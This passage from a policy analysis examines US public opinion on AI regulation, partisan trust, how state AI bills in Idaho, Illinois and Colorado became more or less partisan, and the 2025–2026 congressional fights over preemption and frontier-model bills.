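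Agreement weakens when pollsters ask who should make the rules. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured careful development over rapid progress, but voters agreed little about who should regulate AI (Balara, 2025). In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 52% wanted the federal government rather than the states to take the lead. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would prioritise protecting the public interest, but 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to act independently (Fox News, 2026).

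Voice of the People, by contrast, found large majorities in both parties for an international treaty on large-scale AI programs. A Republican could consistently support a particular treaty while generally preferring that the country act alone. The results may also differ because a treaty someone has just read about sounds more useful than "coordination".

Support for AI rules is broad, but its strength is harder to gauge. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* describes a poll sponsored by the Rainey Center, a think tank, in which 81% of voters said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That figure combines people who would vote on the issue with people who merely think a plan would be good to have. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*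 (2026) found in September that 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but a voter with that preference may still choose another candidate because of the cost of living.

Even people who say they would act on the issue may not, as Battiston and colleagues found with their petition.

### Trust in the government to regulate

Americans who want more AI regulation do not necessarily trust their government to provide it. Pew surveyed 3,605 adults in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

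One explanation is that people trust the government more when their party holds the presidency. Pew asked about confidence in the government in 2024, under Joe Biden, and in February 2026, under Donald Trump. The table shows the share of each party with little or no confidence, as reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
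|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in the government under Biden, and 13 points less likely under Trump. This 29-point swing is in the direction the explanation predicts.

But opinions of AI companies moved the same way, although an election does not change who runs them. Republicans had been 1 point more likely than Democrats to distrust the companies and became 12 points less likely, a swing of 13 points. Subtracting this from the 29 leaves 16 points specific to the government. The other 13 may reflect a broader change in how the parties see AI. The subtraction is only a rough guide, because Trump's support for the industry may have changed people's opinions of the companies too.

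Control of the presidency also cannot explain why 61% of Republicans doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively even with their own party in the White House. Nor does it explain the earlier growth in Democrats' concern about AI, which rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, and by only 5 more points by June 2025.

Democrats may also be judging Trump's policies more than his party. His administration reversed some of the previous government's oversight of AI, which gives people who want strict rules a reason to lose confidence in it. Democrats' trust in the European Union, which has a broad AI law, is consistent with this explanation. Pollsters could separate the two explanations only if a president changed AI policy while in office, or if a president of the other party kept the same policy.

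Ratings of individual companies point to a similar shift. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks well-known companies by reputation. According to The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's score in the poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also became relatively more popular with Republicans.

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier in 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. If people take cues from the president, this dispute should have made Anthropic less popular with Republicans than other AI companies. However, the company first appeared in the ranking that year, so its gap before the dispute is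 unknown. Many respondents may also have known little about the company, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% of adults used its chatbot, Claude, while 44% used ChatGPT.

### Which party handles AI better

Political scientists call the public's habit of trusting one party more than another on a subject "issue ownership." In September 2026, two polls published a week apart had opposite results on which party had the advantage on AI. Voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans more, by 42% to 40% (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Rasmussen Reports then found what it called a "significant advantage" for Democrats.

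The first result was a statistical tie. When one party gains a respondent, the other often loses one, so the margin of error is larger for a lead than for either party's share. In a sample of 1,000 people, the margin on a lead of 42% to 40% is about 5.6 points even before weighting. The New York Times/Siena result is therefore compatible with anything from a Democratic lead of 3 points to a Republican lead of 7.

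Other polls show how much the answer options affect the results. The last column of the table gives the Democratic share among respondents who chose either party.

| Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, both or no opinion | Democrats' share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |
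| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |

In the April Fox News (2026) poll, almost everyone chose one party as better on AI, and 84% of Republicans chose their own. The September AP-NORC poll included the option of trusting neither party, and 39% chose it. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters in that poll thought their own party was better at handling AI, while roughly 3 in 10 trusted neither. Pressing people to choose a party can therefore make opinion look more partisan than it is.

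Answer options do not fully explain the differences between the polls, because Democrats did clearly better in the Quinnipiac University Poll even among people who chose a party. Voters in that poll also wanted Democrats to win the House of Representatives, by 51% to 39%, so some may have had no particular view about AI and simply named the party they preferred overall. But in the New York Times/Siena poll, Democrats led on every other issue, including the economy by 7 points, and still did not lead on AI. Different samples and wording may be responsible. Rasmussen Reports did its interviews just after the New York Times/Siena poll came out, so opinion may also have shifted in mid-September, when Trump was attacking people who warned of catastrophe from AI.

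The partisan gap is much larger when a question names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better, a gap of 65 points. In the same survey, the gap on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI was only 24 points. Because the two questions cover different things, the 41-point difference does not measure the effect of naming politicians, but it suggests how partisan the subject could become if people start to associate each position with a politician.

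The 65-point gap on AI regulation was still the smallest among the eight issues. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. On AI regulation, 22% of each party's supporters thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the survey, concluded that the public is waiting to see what politicians will do.

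Democrats have gained little from Trump's unpopularity on AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but only 23% trusted Democrats more than Republicans on the issue. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that the share who thought Trump had handled AI poorly rose 7 points between March and September, to 57%. In early October, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that Democrats still had only a small advantage and that many people were unsure or trusted neither party.

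## What turns a state AI bill into a party dispute

Most voters in both parties want more regulation of AI, but legislators vote on particular bills. Some early state AI bills passed with no votes against, while others divided legislators along party lines. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) tried to explain the difference by surveying state legislators and following five AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado through their hearings and votes.

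### Four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues argue that four features of a bill can set the parties against each other, including how its sponsors define the problem. The sponsor of a bill on hiring software could say the problem is that applicants don't know software is screening them, or that the software discriminates by race. Neither party has a traditional position on undisclosed screening, but the two parties have argued about racial discrimination for decades, so legislators already know where their side stands on it.

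The choice of policy tool can also divide the parties. Requiring a company to tell people that it uses AI costs little, but requiring it to test its software and report the results to a state agency costs more and enlarges the government's role, which Republicans are more likely to oppose.

Witnesses give legislators cues. When civil rights groups testify for a bill and business associations testify against it, members of both parties recognize their usual allies. Academics have weaker ties to the parties, so legislators on both sides may listen to them.

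Finally, sponsors must place the bill in a policy field, which political scientists call a policy subsystem. Insurance, policing and education each have their own committees, lobbyists and long-running arguments, and a bill in one of these fields inherits them. AI has no settled field, so sponsors can often choose the one where they expect the least opposition. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping".

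A legislator who wants to regulate the software landlords use to choose tenants could write a civil rights bill or a privacy bill. The civil rights bill would probably revive old arguments between tenants' groups and landlords. A privacy bill that lets applicants see and correct their data would probably win more Republican votes. But a landlord could obey the privacy law and still use software that wrongly rejects Black applicants more often than white ones.

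The triggers tend to occur together. An insurance bill, for example, attracts insurance lobbyists, who bring their own account of the problem and their preferred remedy. With only five laws to compare, nobody can work out how much each trigger contributed.

### What legislators said

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices took part (about 2%), though they came from 44 states. Among those offices, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

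Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what the government should do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans (53%) wanted the government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules, and another 8% wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building the government's own expertise in AI.

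The gap between the parties varied widely by policy field. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65% and 29%, a split similar to the one Quinnipiac found among voters in 2026. For self-driving cars, over which the parties had no long-standing dispute, the figures were 28% and 31%.

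Republicans considered it more important to listen to private companies than Democrats did. But on ethical and social questions, both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups.

These results are fairly imprecise because the sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even if the sample had been random, the 29-point gap on formal regulation would have a margin of error of about 17 points. A survey this small could also easily miss a gap of 10 or 15 points on whether to start regulating now, so the lack of a significant difference on that question is weak evidence of agreement. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

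### Idaho drops the bias test

In 2019, Idaho became the first state to pass a law on pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit another crime. Judges can use the scores when they set bail. Greg Chaney, a Republican, introduced a bill to ban any tool unless its users had shown it to be "free of bias".

At the committee hearing, supporters argued that the tools let in racial bias. Representative Hartgen denied that such bias existed. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers also opposed the bill, because the tools might help replace cash bail, which is hard on poor defendants. Chaney and his allies then began to emphasize the tools' secrecy instead. They said the public should be able to see how the tools worked, whatever members thought about race.

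The amended bill dropped the requirement to prove that a tool was unbiased. It opened the tools' records to public inspection, stopped companies from withholding them as trade secrets and let defendants review the calculations behind their own scores. The House passed this version 66 to 2, with Hartgen in favour, according to the Idaho Legislature. After further amendments, the Senate approved it 33 to 0 and the House 60 to 0.

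Transparency appealed to groups that rarely agree. In *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019), the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, supported the bill as a way to limit racial bias but wanted it to be stronger. Haunschild (2019), in *House Bill 118*, rated it favourably for the conservative Idaho Freedom Foundation because it gave the public more access to information.

An ACLU representative told legislators about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. That helped turn a bill about criminal justice into one about how the government uses AI, and some earlier opponents became interested.

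Idaho's unanimous votes are weaker evidence about party conflict than they appear, because Republicans dominated the legislature and led both sides of the early argument. Race was not the only obstacle. Chaney said the committee got "bogged down" in the technical problem of proving a tool unbiased, according to MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*.

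The bail industry also had a commercial reason to support the bill, because bail insurers lose business when courts release people without bail. The head of their trade association, the American Bail Coalition, helped draft and amend the text. Jacobson and colleagues think sponsors of other bills could seek similar support, since an industry threatened by AI may persuade Republicans to accept regulation.

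The new wording won near-unanimous support but left defendants and outside researchers to find any bias themselves. MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* reports that Chaney hoped somebody would "push the issues".

### Illinois adds race to a hiring law

A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell job applicants if software would analyse their recorded interviews, explain how the software worked and get their consent. One Republican, Representative Davidsmeyer, called it a good "personal protection bill". The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 2557* (2019) records final votes of 58 to 0 in the Senate and 115 to 0 in the House.

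The sharpest criticism came from a Democrat, Representative Mary Flowers, who called the practice "racist artificial intelligence" and argued that the bill gave employers "a way out" because they could point to an applicant's consent while their software screened out minorities. The sponsor, Jaime Andrade, replied that companies were already using the software and that the bill was a first step. TechTarget's *A backlash emerges over automated interviewing* describes the debate and adds that HireVue, a leading seller of such software, supported the law.

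In 2021, Andrade returned with a bill that dealt with race directly. Employers that relied solely on AI to decide whom to interview in person would have to report applicants' race and ethnicity, and a state department would look for signs of bias. The bill cleared its first committee 12 to 0, but some Republicans then objected to the burden on small businesses. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 53* (2021) shows that it passed the House 112 to 5 and the Senate 43 to 11.

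Jacobson and colleagues describe this as an emerging partisan divide. That description fits the Senate but not the House. Democrats held 73 of the 118 House seats, so at least 39 Republicans must have voted yes. If the 11 senators who voted no were all Republicans, they made up a majority of the party's 18 senators.

The new bill changed both how the problem was defined and the policy tool, so the votes do not show whether Republicans objected to the subject of race or to the reporting requirement. That requirement was also narrow. An employer whose manager glanced at the software's choices could argue that it did not rely solely on AI and so had nothing to report.

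### Colorado's two bills

In 2021, Colorado considered a bill on insurers' use of algorithms and outside data, such as credit scores and shopping habits. Its supporters talked about race throughout. Kuwik (2021), in *Restrict Insurers’ Use of External Consumer Data*, told senators that lenders were more than twice as likely to refuse Black adults several kinds of credit, which can lead to lower credit scores. Nieberg (2021) reported that another witness compared the insurers' practices to redlining, banks' refusal, starting in the 1930s, to lend in minority neighbourhoods.

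The witnesses formed two familiar camps. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported the bill. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes. No academics testified. Opponents said that unfair discrimination was already illegal and that the bill might raise premiums.

Colorado's 2021 bill to restrict insurers' use of external consumer data passed a Senate committee by 4 to 3, with every Democrat in favour and every Republican against. The House passed it by 41 to 23 and the Senate by 21 to 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data*, 2021). Jacobson and colleagues call this a party-line vote, which is nearly right, but the Senate had only 20 Democrats, so at least one Republican must have supported the bill.

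The law bans insurers from using data or algorithms that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Insurers must assess their systems for discrimination and report to the state insurance commissioner. Jacobson and colleagues say the law lacks enforcement, but according to the legislature's summary, the commissioner may investigate insurers and use their reports in regulatory or legal action. Unlike Idaho's law, it protects companies' submissions as trade secrets.

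A year later, Colorado restricted facial recognition. The law requires state and local agencies to file a notice before using it, and it temporarily barred schools from signing new contracts for it (Colorado General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition*, 2022). These were formal rules, and racial bias was one of the arguments for them, so two of the triggers were present.

Republicans nevertheless split roughly in half. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022) shows Republican senators voting 7 to 7 on the final version, but the site seems to count one yes vote, from a senator who left the Republican Party that August, as Democratic. Counting that senator as a Republican would make the party's vote 8 to 7 in favour. Some of the supporters had vocally opposed the insurance bill.

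Jacobson and colleagues offer several reasons. Six academics testified for the bill, while only a trade association and Clearview AI, a young facial recognition company, testified against it. The police were divided, and an association of police chiefs backed a pause on new purchases. The bill also covered schools, so it was about more than policing.

A simpler explanation for much of this may be that Republicans who dislike both government surveillance and business regulation voted on those grounds, without paying much attention to race. Idaho's law and Colorado's facial recognition law mainly restricted the government, while the Illinois reporting rule and Colorado's insurance law imposed duties on private businesses.

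### What race-based framing gained and lost

The table compares the five laws. The last column combines both chambers' final votes and leaves out members who did not vote.

| Law | Place of race in the argument | What the law does about bias | Share voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, bail software | Raised, then dropped | Lets outsiders look for it | 0% |
| Illinois 2019, video interviews | Raised mainly by a critic | Nothing directly | 0% |
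| Illinois 2021, race reporting | Central | Makes employers report data so that the state can look for it | 9% |
| Colorado 2021, insurance | Central | Bans unfair discrimination and makes insurers check for it | 38% |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | One concern among several | Restricts government use of the technology | 19% |

The laws that did the most to address discrimination in private business met more opposition than the two that passed unanimously. This roughly fits the COVID-19 experiments on racial disparities, but legislators may have objected to the cost of the rules rather than to their focus on discrimination.

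Talking about race helped produce the most demanding rule. Colorado's insurance law required companies to look for discrimination, which neither of the unanimous laws did. Its sponsors could lose nearly every Republican vote and still pass it because Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office. In a state with divided government, the same bill might have failed, and then avoiding the subject of race would have been the only way to pass any law.

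Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on weak rules may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which the parties vote together but want opposite things. Democrats may accept a notice requirement as a step towards stronger rules, while Republicans accept it because it is cheap and implies that the state approves of the software. In Illinois, the agreement weakened within two years, as soon as Andrade proposed a reporting duty.

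Party conflict did not obviously slow these laws down. Colorado's insurance bill took 126 days from introduction to signature. Both Illinois bills took 177 days, although only one passed unanimously. Idaho's bill took 48 days. State legislatures meet for fixed sessions, so a bill tends to either pass within the year or die.

Delay would therefore show up mainly in bills that failed, but Jacobson and colleagues chose only laws that passed, partly because these have fuller records. The four triggers may explain how party conflict changes the content of successful laws, but we cannot tell from these cases how often it stops a bill from passing.

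### State laws from 2024 to 2026

Colorado is the best later test of these triggers. In May 2024 it passed the country's first comprehensive AI law, covering systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or insurance. The law focused on "algorithmic discrimination" and imposed formal duties on developers and users of AI, so the triggers would predict a dispute between the parties.

Much of the resistance to the Colorado AI Act came from companies and from Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat. Critics called the law unworkable, the legislature postponed it, and Polis set up a working group to revise it. The group's unanimous recommendations became a new bill in 2026, according to Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

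Colorado's replacement law drops the concept of algorithmic discrimination (Alston & Bird, 2026) and moves away from broad impact assessments (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law*, 2026). Companies must instead tell people when software influences an important decision, explain unfavorable decisions, let people correct mistakes in their data and offer a human review.

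The new bill passed the Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Such broad support is to be expected given the triggers, because the sponsors had chosen a less divisive problem and softer tools, and had brought the opposing groups together in advance. Colorado General Assembly (2026) lists the state's ACLU and a disability rights coalition among the witnesses in favour.

But these votes are weak evidence of Republican support for regulating AI. If the bill had failed, the stricter 2024 law would have taken effect in June 2026, so even a legislator who wanted no AI rules had a good reason to vote yes.

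The bill's main sponsor, Democratic senator Robert Rodriguez, said that "everybody lost and everybody won" (KUNC, *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law*, 2026). Colorado House Democrats (2026) still described the bill as protection from discrimination. In *Colorado legislature again amends landmark AI law*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group, objects that the law exempts many industries and does not let people sue.

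Colorado's revised law takes effect in January 2027, more than two and a half years after the state passed the original. Disagreement among Democrats and pressure from business seem to explain the delay better than conflict between the parties.

A smaller Colorado bill fits the triggers less well. In 2024 the state passed a very mild measure that reorganized a task force to study AI and biometric technology. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows that five of the 12 Republican senators and one Democrat voted against it.

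Republican states have passed AI laws too. Utah's 2024 law mainly requires companies to disclose when people are dealing with AI. In Texas, the Republican Giovanni Capriglione first proposed a broad bill resembling Colorado's 2024 law, then replaced it with a narrower one, which passed in 2025. The Texas law forbids designing or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal results alone do not prove a violation. Discrimination was thus an acceptable subject for a Republican sponsor, as long as the state had to prove intent.

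Other states have concentrated on catastrophic harm. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes an Illinois law that requires reports on dangers from the largest AI models, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The law resembles laws California and New York adopted in late 2025. It also requires yearly independent audits, a demanding requirement that should have provoked Republicans, but it passed "with broad support", according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026).

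That support fits the idea that the definition of the problem matters more than the tool, since neither party has an established position on AI-assisted weapons. However, Democrats control all three states, so these laws did not need Republican votes. "Broad support" in such a legislature is also much weaker evidence than a count of votes by party.

Sponsors elsewhere seem to be making similar choices. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, reports that legislators have replaced broad bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, with narrower ones on children's chatbots, employment and catastrophic risk. Levy's explanation is that governors had vetoed or otherwise blocked the earlier bills because they thought them too hard on the industry, though the change also looks like subsystem shopping.

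Observers disagree about whether state AI policy is becoming more partisan. *The politics of AI innovation in the US states*, by Jacobson and colleagues in Tech Policy Press, says that it is. It cites a 2024 study by Parinandi and others in which legislators' party and ideology played a growing role, although one party's control of the whole state government did not explain which states adopted AI laws. But in February 2026, NPR Illinois described Democrats and Republicans in the states coming together on AI and data centres. The political scientist David Primo told the broadcaster that big technology companies had "scrambled" the usual alignments.

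Both accounts could be true if the parties agree on more subjects than before but disagree more sharply on a few. The four triggers also leave out clear signals from national leaders, which were rare between 2019 and 2022. By 2026, President Trump had told states not to regulate AI. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said many in Washington were "captive to special interests". A bill can avoid all four triggers and still become partisan if a president opposes it.

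### The campaign against "woke AI"

Republicans have their own argument about race and AI. In July 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if they meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Its main target is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a set of ideas and programmes intended to help disadvantaged groups.

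The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes, America's founders and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them. Google's Gemini had produced images like these in early 2024, and Google stopped it from generating pictures of people while it worked on the problem.

Supporters of Colorado's 2024 law and supporters of the executive order both object to biased AI, but they mean different things by "bias". Suppose a hiring program recommends 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and its developer adjusts it until both figures are 25%. Someone worried about discrimination may think the change removed a bias, while someone worried about "woke AI" may think it added one. So "bias" no longer refers to a problem that both parties want to solve.

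The Trump administration has used this argument against state laws. In a second executive order, issued in December 2025, it claimed that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. EPIC calls the Colorado law a prime target of the administration's wider attempt to override state AI rules. Colorado later dropped the concept of algorithmic discrimination, but businesses had been attacking the law since 2024, so the federal campaign was at most one of several reasons for the change.

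The July order is a good example of the problem-definition trigger, because it ties AI to a cultural conflict in which each party already has a position. It also uses a tool that many Republicans can accept, setting conditions on what the government buys without formally regulating private companies. However, a developer that wants federal contracts may change its models for everyone.

Racial and cultural conflict seems to have sped up government action in this case. Trump signed the order six months after returning to office, whereas Colorado's 2024 law never took effect in its original form. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a president can sign an order without a vote, and Colorado was trying to regulate far more than government purchases.

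It is harder to tell whether talk of "woke AI" changes what voters want. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on ChatGPT's perceived bias comes closest to testing this, but they warned participants about partisan bias, not racial bias, and did not measure support for anti-discrimination rules.

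## Party conflict and federal AI law in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most capable AI models (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but Congress has passed nothing comparable. In March 2023, Hickok told a House committee that the country lacked the laws and the expertise to manage AI (Hickok and Rotenberg, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, 2026). Measured from that hearing, the policy delay would be three years and nine months by December 2026. Most voters in both parties want more regulation, so a divided public does not obviously explain the delay.

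### How a divided Congress delays a law

Members of the majority party chair the committees in each chamber of Congress, and a chair can usually stop a bill by never holding a vote on it. A change of majority can therefore waste years of work. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, sought bipartisan support for AI legislation. Republicans won the Senate in November 2024, and within days Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reported that Schumer's framework was "dead" and that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, would chair the Commerce Committee. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame Schumer for the failure, because he did much of the work in private meetings.

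Even a party with a Senate majority usually needs votes from the other party, because ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025 and 2026, so they needed at least seven Democrats. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but they are supposed to deal only with spending and taxes.

The president can then veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

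A party may also oppose a bill it likes, because passing it would give the other party a success to advertise at the next election. In a letter of 19 November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He described the next two years as an "audition" for Democrats and suggested that a special AI committee could help make them the party Americans trust. That possible gain gives Democrats a reason to act quickly and Republican senators a reason to hesitate, even if they want the same rules.

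### The fight over state laws

Congress came closest to passing a major AI measure in 2025, when Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This is a form of federal preemption, in which a national rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Because it was a budget bill, Republicans would not need Democratic votes to pass it in the Senate.

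Republican backers of the moratorium on state AI laws lost the votes of their own party. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz at the end of June and abandoned it less than 24 hours later, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That vote makes senators look more united than they were. Cruz had led the campaign for the moratorium but voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. The 99 senators agreed only to drop one provision from one bill. Many still wanted some kind of preemption, and House Republican leaders tried to add it to the annual defence bill later that year before giving up.

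President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so California and the others could go on enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stopped them. The order let the White House move much faster than Congress, though the White House was using it to reduce regulation.

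### The bills of 2026

By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Four proposals for the most advanced models stand out.

| Proposal | Main requirements | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Freezes state laws on AI development for three years |
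| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Sets uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | A duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Power to block a model after showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

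Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, together wrote a 269-page draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected for a different reason, saying the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

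House Democrats had a tactical reason to reject the draft, since winning a majority in the November elections would let them write a stronger bill and take the credit for it. They already had a panel considering which AI policies to pursue if they won, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). But they may also have sincerely opposed freezing state laws for three years. The rejection fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence that party rivalry alone stopped the bill.

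In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others turned part of the draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes another sponsor, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, who said the bill focused only on "the handful of companies" that develop the most advanced models.

The Senate draft was stricter in one respect. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators wanted to combine a power to keep dangerous models off the market with a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others.

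Anthropic circulated its own bill privately until Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, partly because evaluators would not need a licence. The company conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

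All four proposals combine new federal duties with limits on state laws. Developers gain from a single national rule, while states with stricter laws lose some of their protection. Much of the argument in 2026 was therefore about how much state power to give up in exchange for federal rules. Legislators who want AI regulated can still disagree about this.

### Divisions inside the parties

Each party is divided over AI. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the people who shape American AI policy into six groups: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The Tech Right believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should replace state rules.

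Republican populists distrust the same companies. Josh Hawley, a Missouri senator, opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. In September 2025 Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme. A Republican can therefore support strict AI rules without adopting Democrats' general view of business.

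Democrats disagree about which harms deserve attention. In his letter, Hickenlooper warns of catastrophic incidents and suggests a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until people can no longer control them. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) take the opposite view. They argue that the government could use existing laws instead of panicking, and that AI companies' high spending might be the real reason for a slowdown.

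Many Democrats worry about both kinds of harm. Hickenlooper also mentions jobs and energy bills. Maryland senator Chris Van Hollen published a plan in November that combines independent safety tests with measures on the cost of data centres. Democrats disagree about tactics. Roll Call reports that some are willing to compromise with Republicans, while others want sweeping rules.

Bristow and colleagues worried that each party would side with one of the rival expert camps. This has not happened so far, and the mix of views within each party makes some unusual alliances possible. Suppose the Senate has 55 Democrats and 45 Republicans, and a bill requiring independent tests of frontier models needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If every Republican opposes the bill, it fails even if every Democrat supports it. But if 12 Republicans support it because they distrust the AI companies, it can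 reach 60 votes even if seven Democrats reject it as too weak.

Such an alliance is easier to build against a bill than for one. Senators who think a bill is too strict and senators who think it is too weak can both vote no without agreeing on anything else. To pass a law, they have to agree on who does the testing, who can sue and which state laws stay in force. People with very different objections united against the moratorium, but they had no shared plan to put in its place.

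### Campaign money

AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million. Of that, the Tech Right spent $27.9 million, and groups that favour safety rules or a populist approach spent $44.4 million.

The best-known industry group, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. It has one committee for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans, which suggests that its donors wanted allies in both parties. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix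 Dems' AI problem*.

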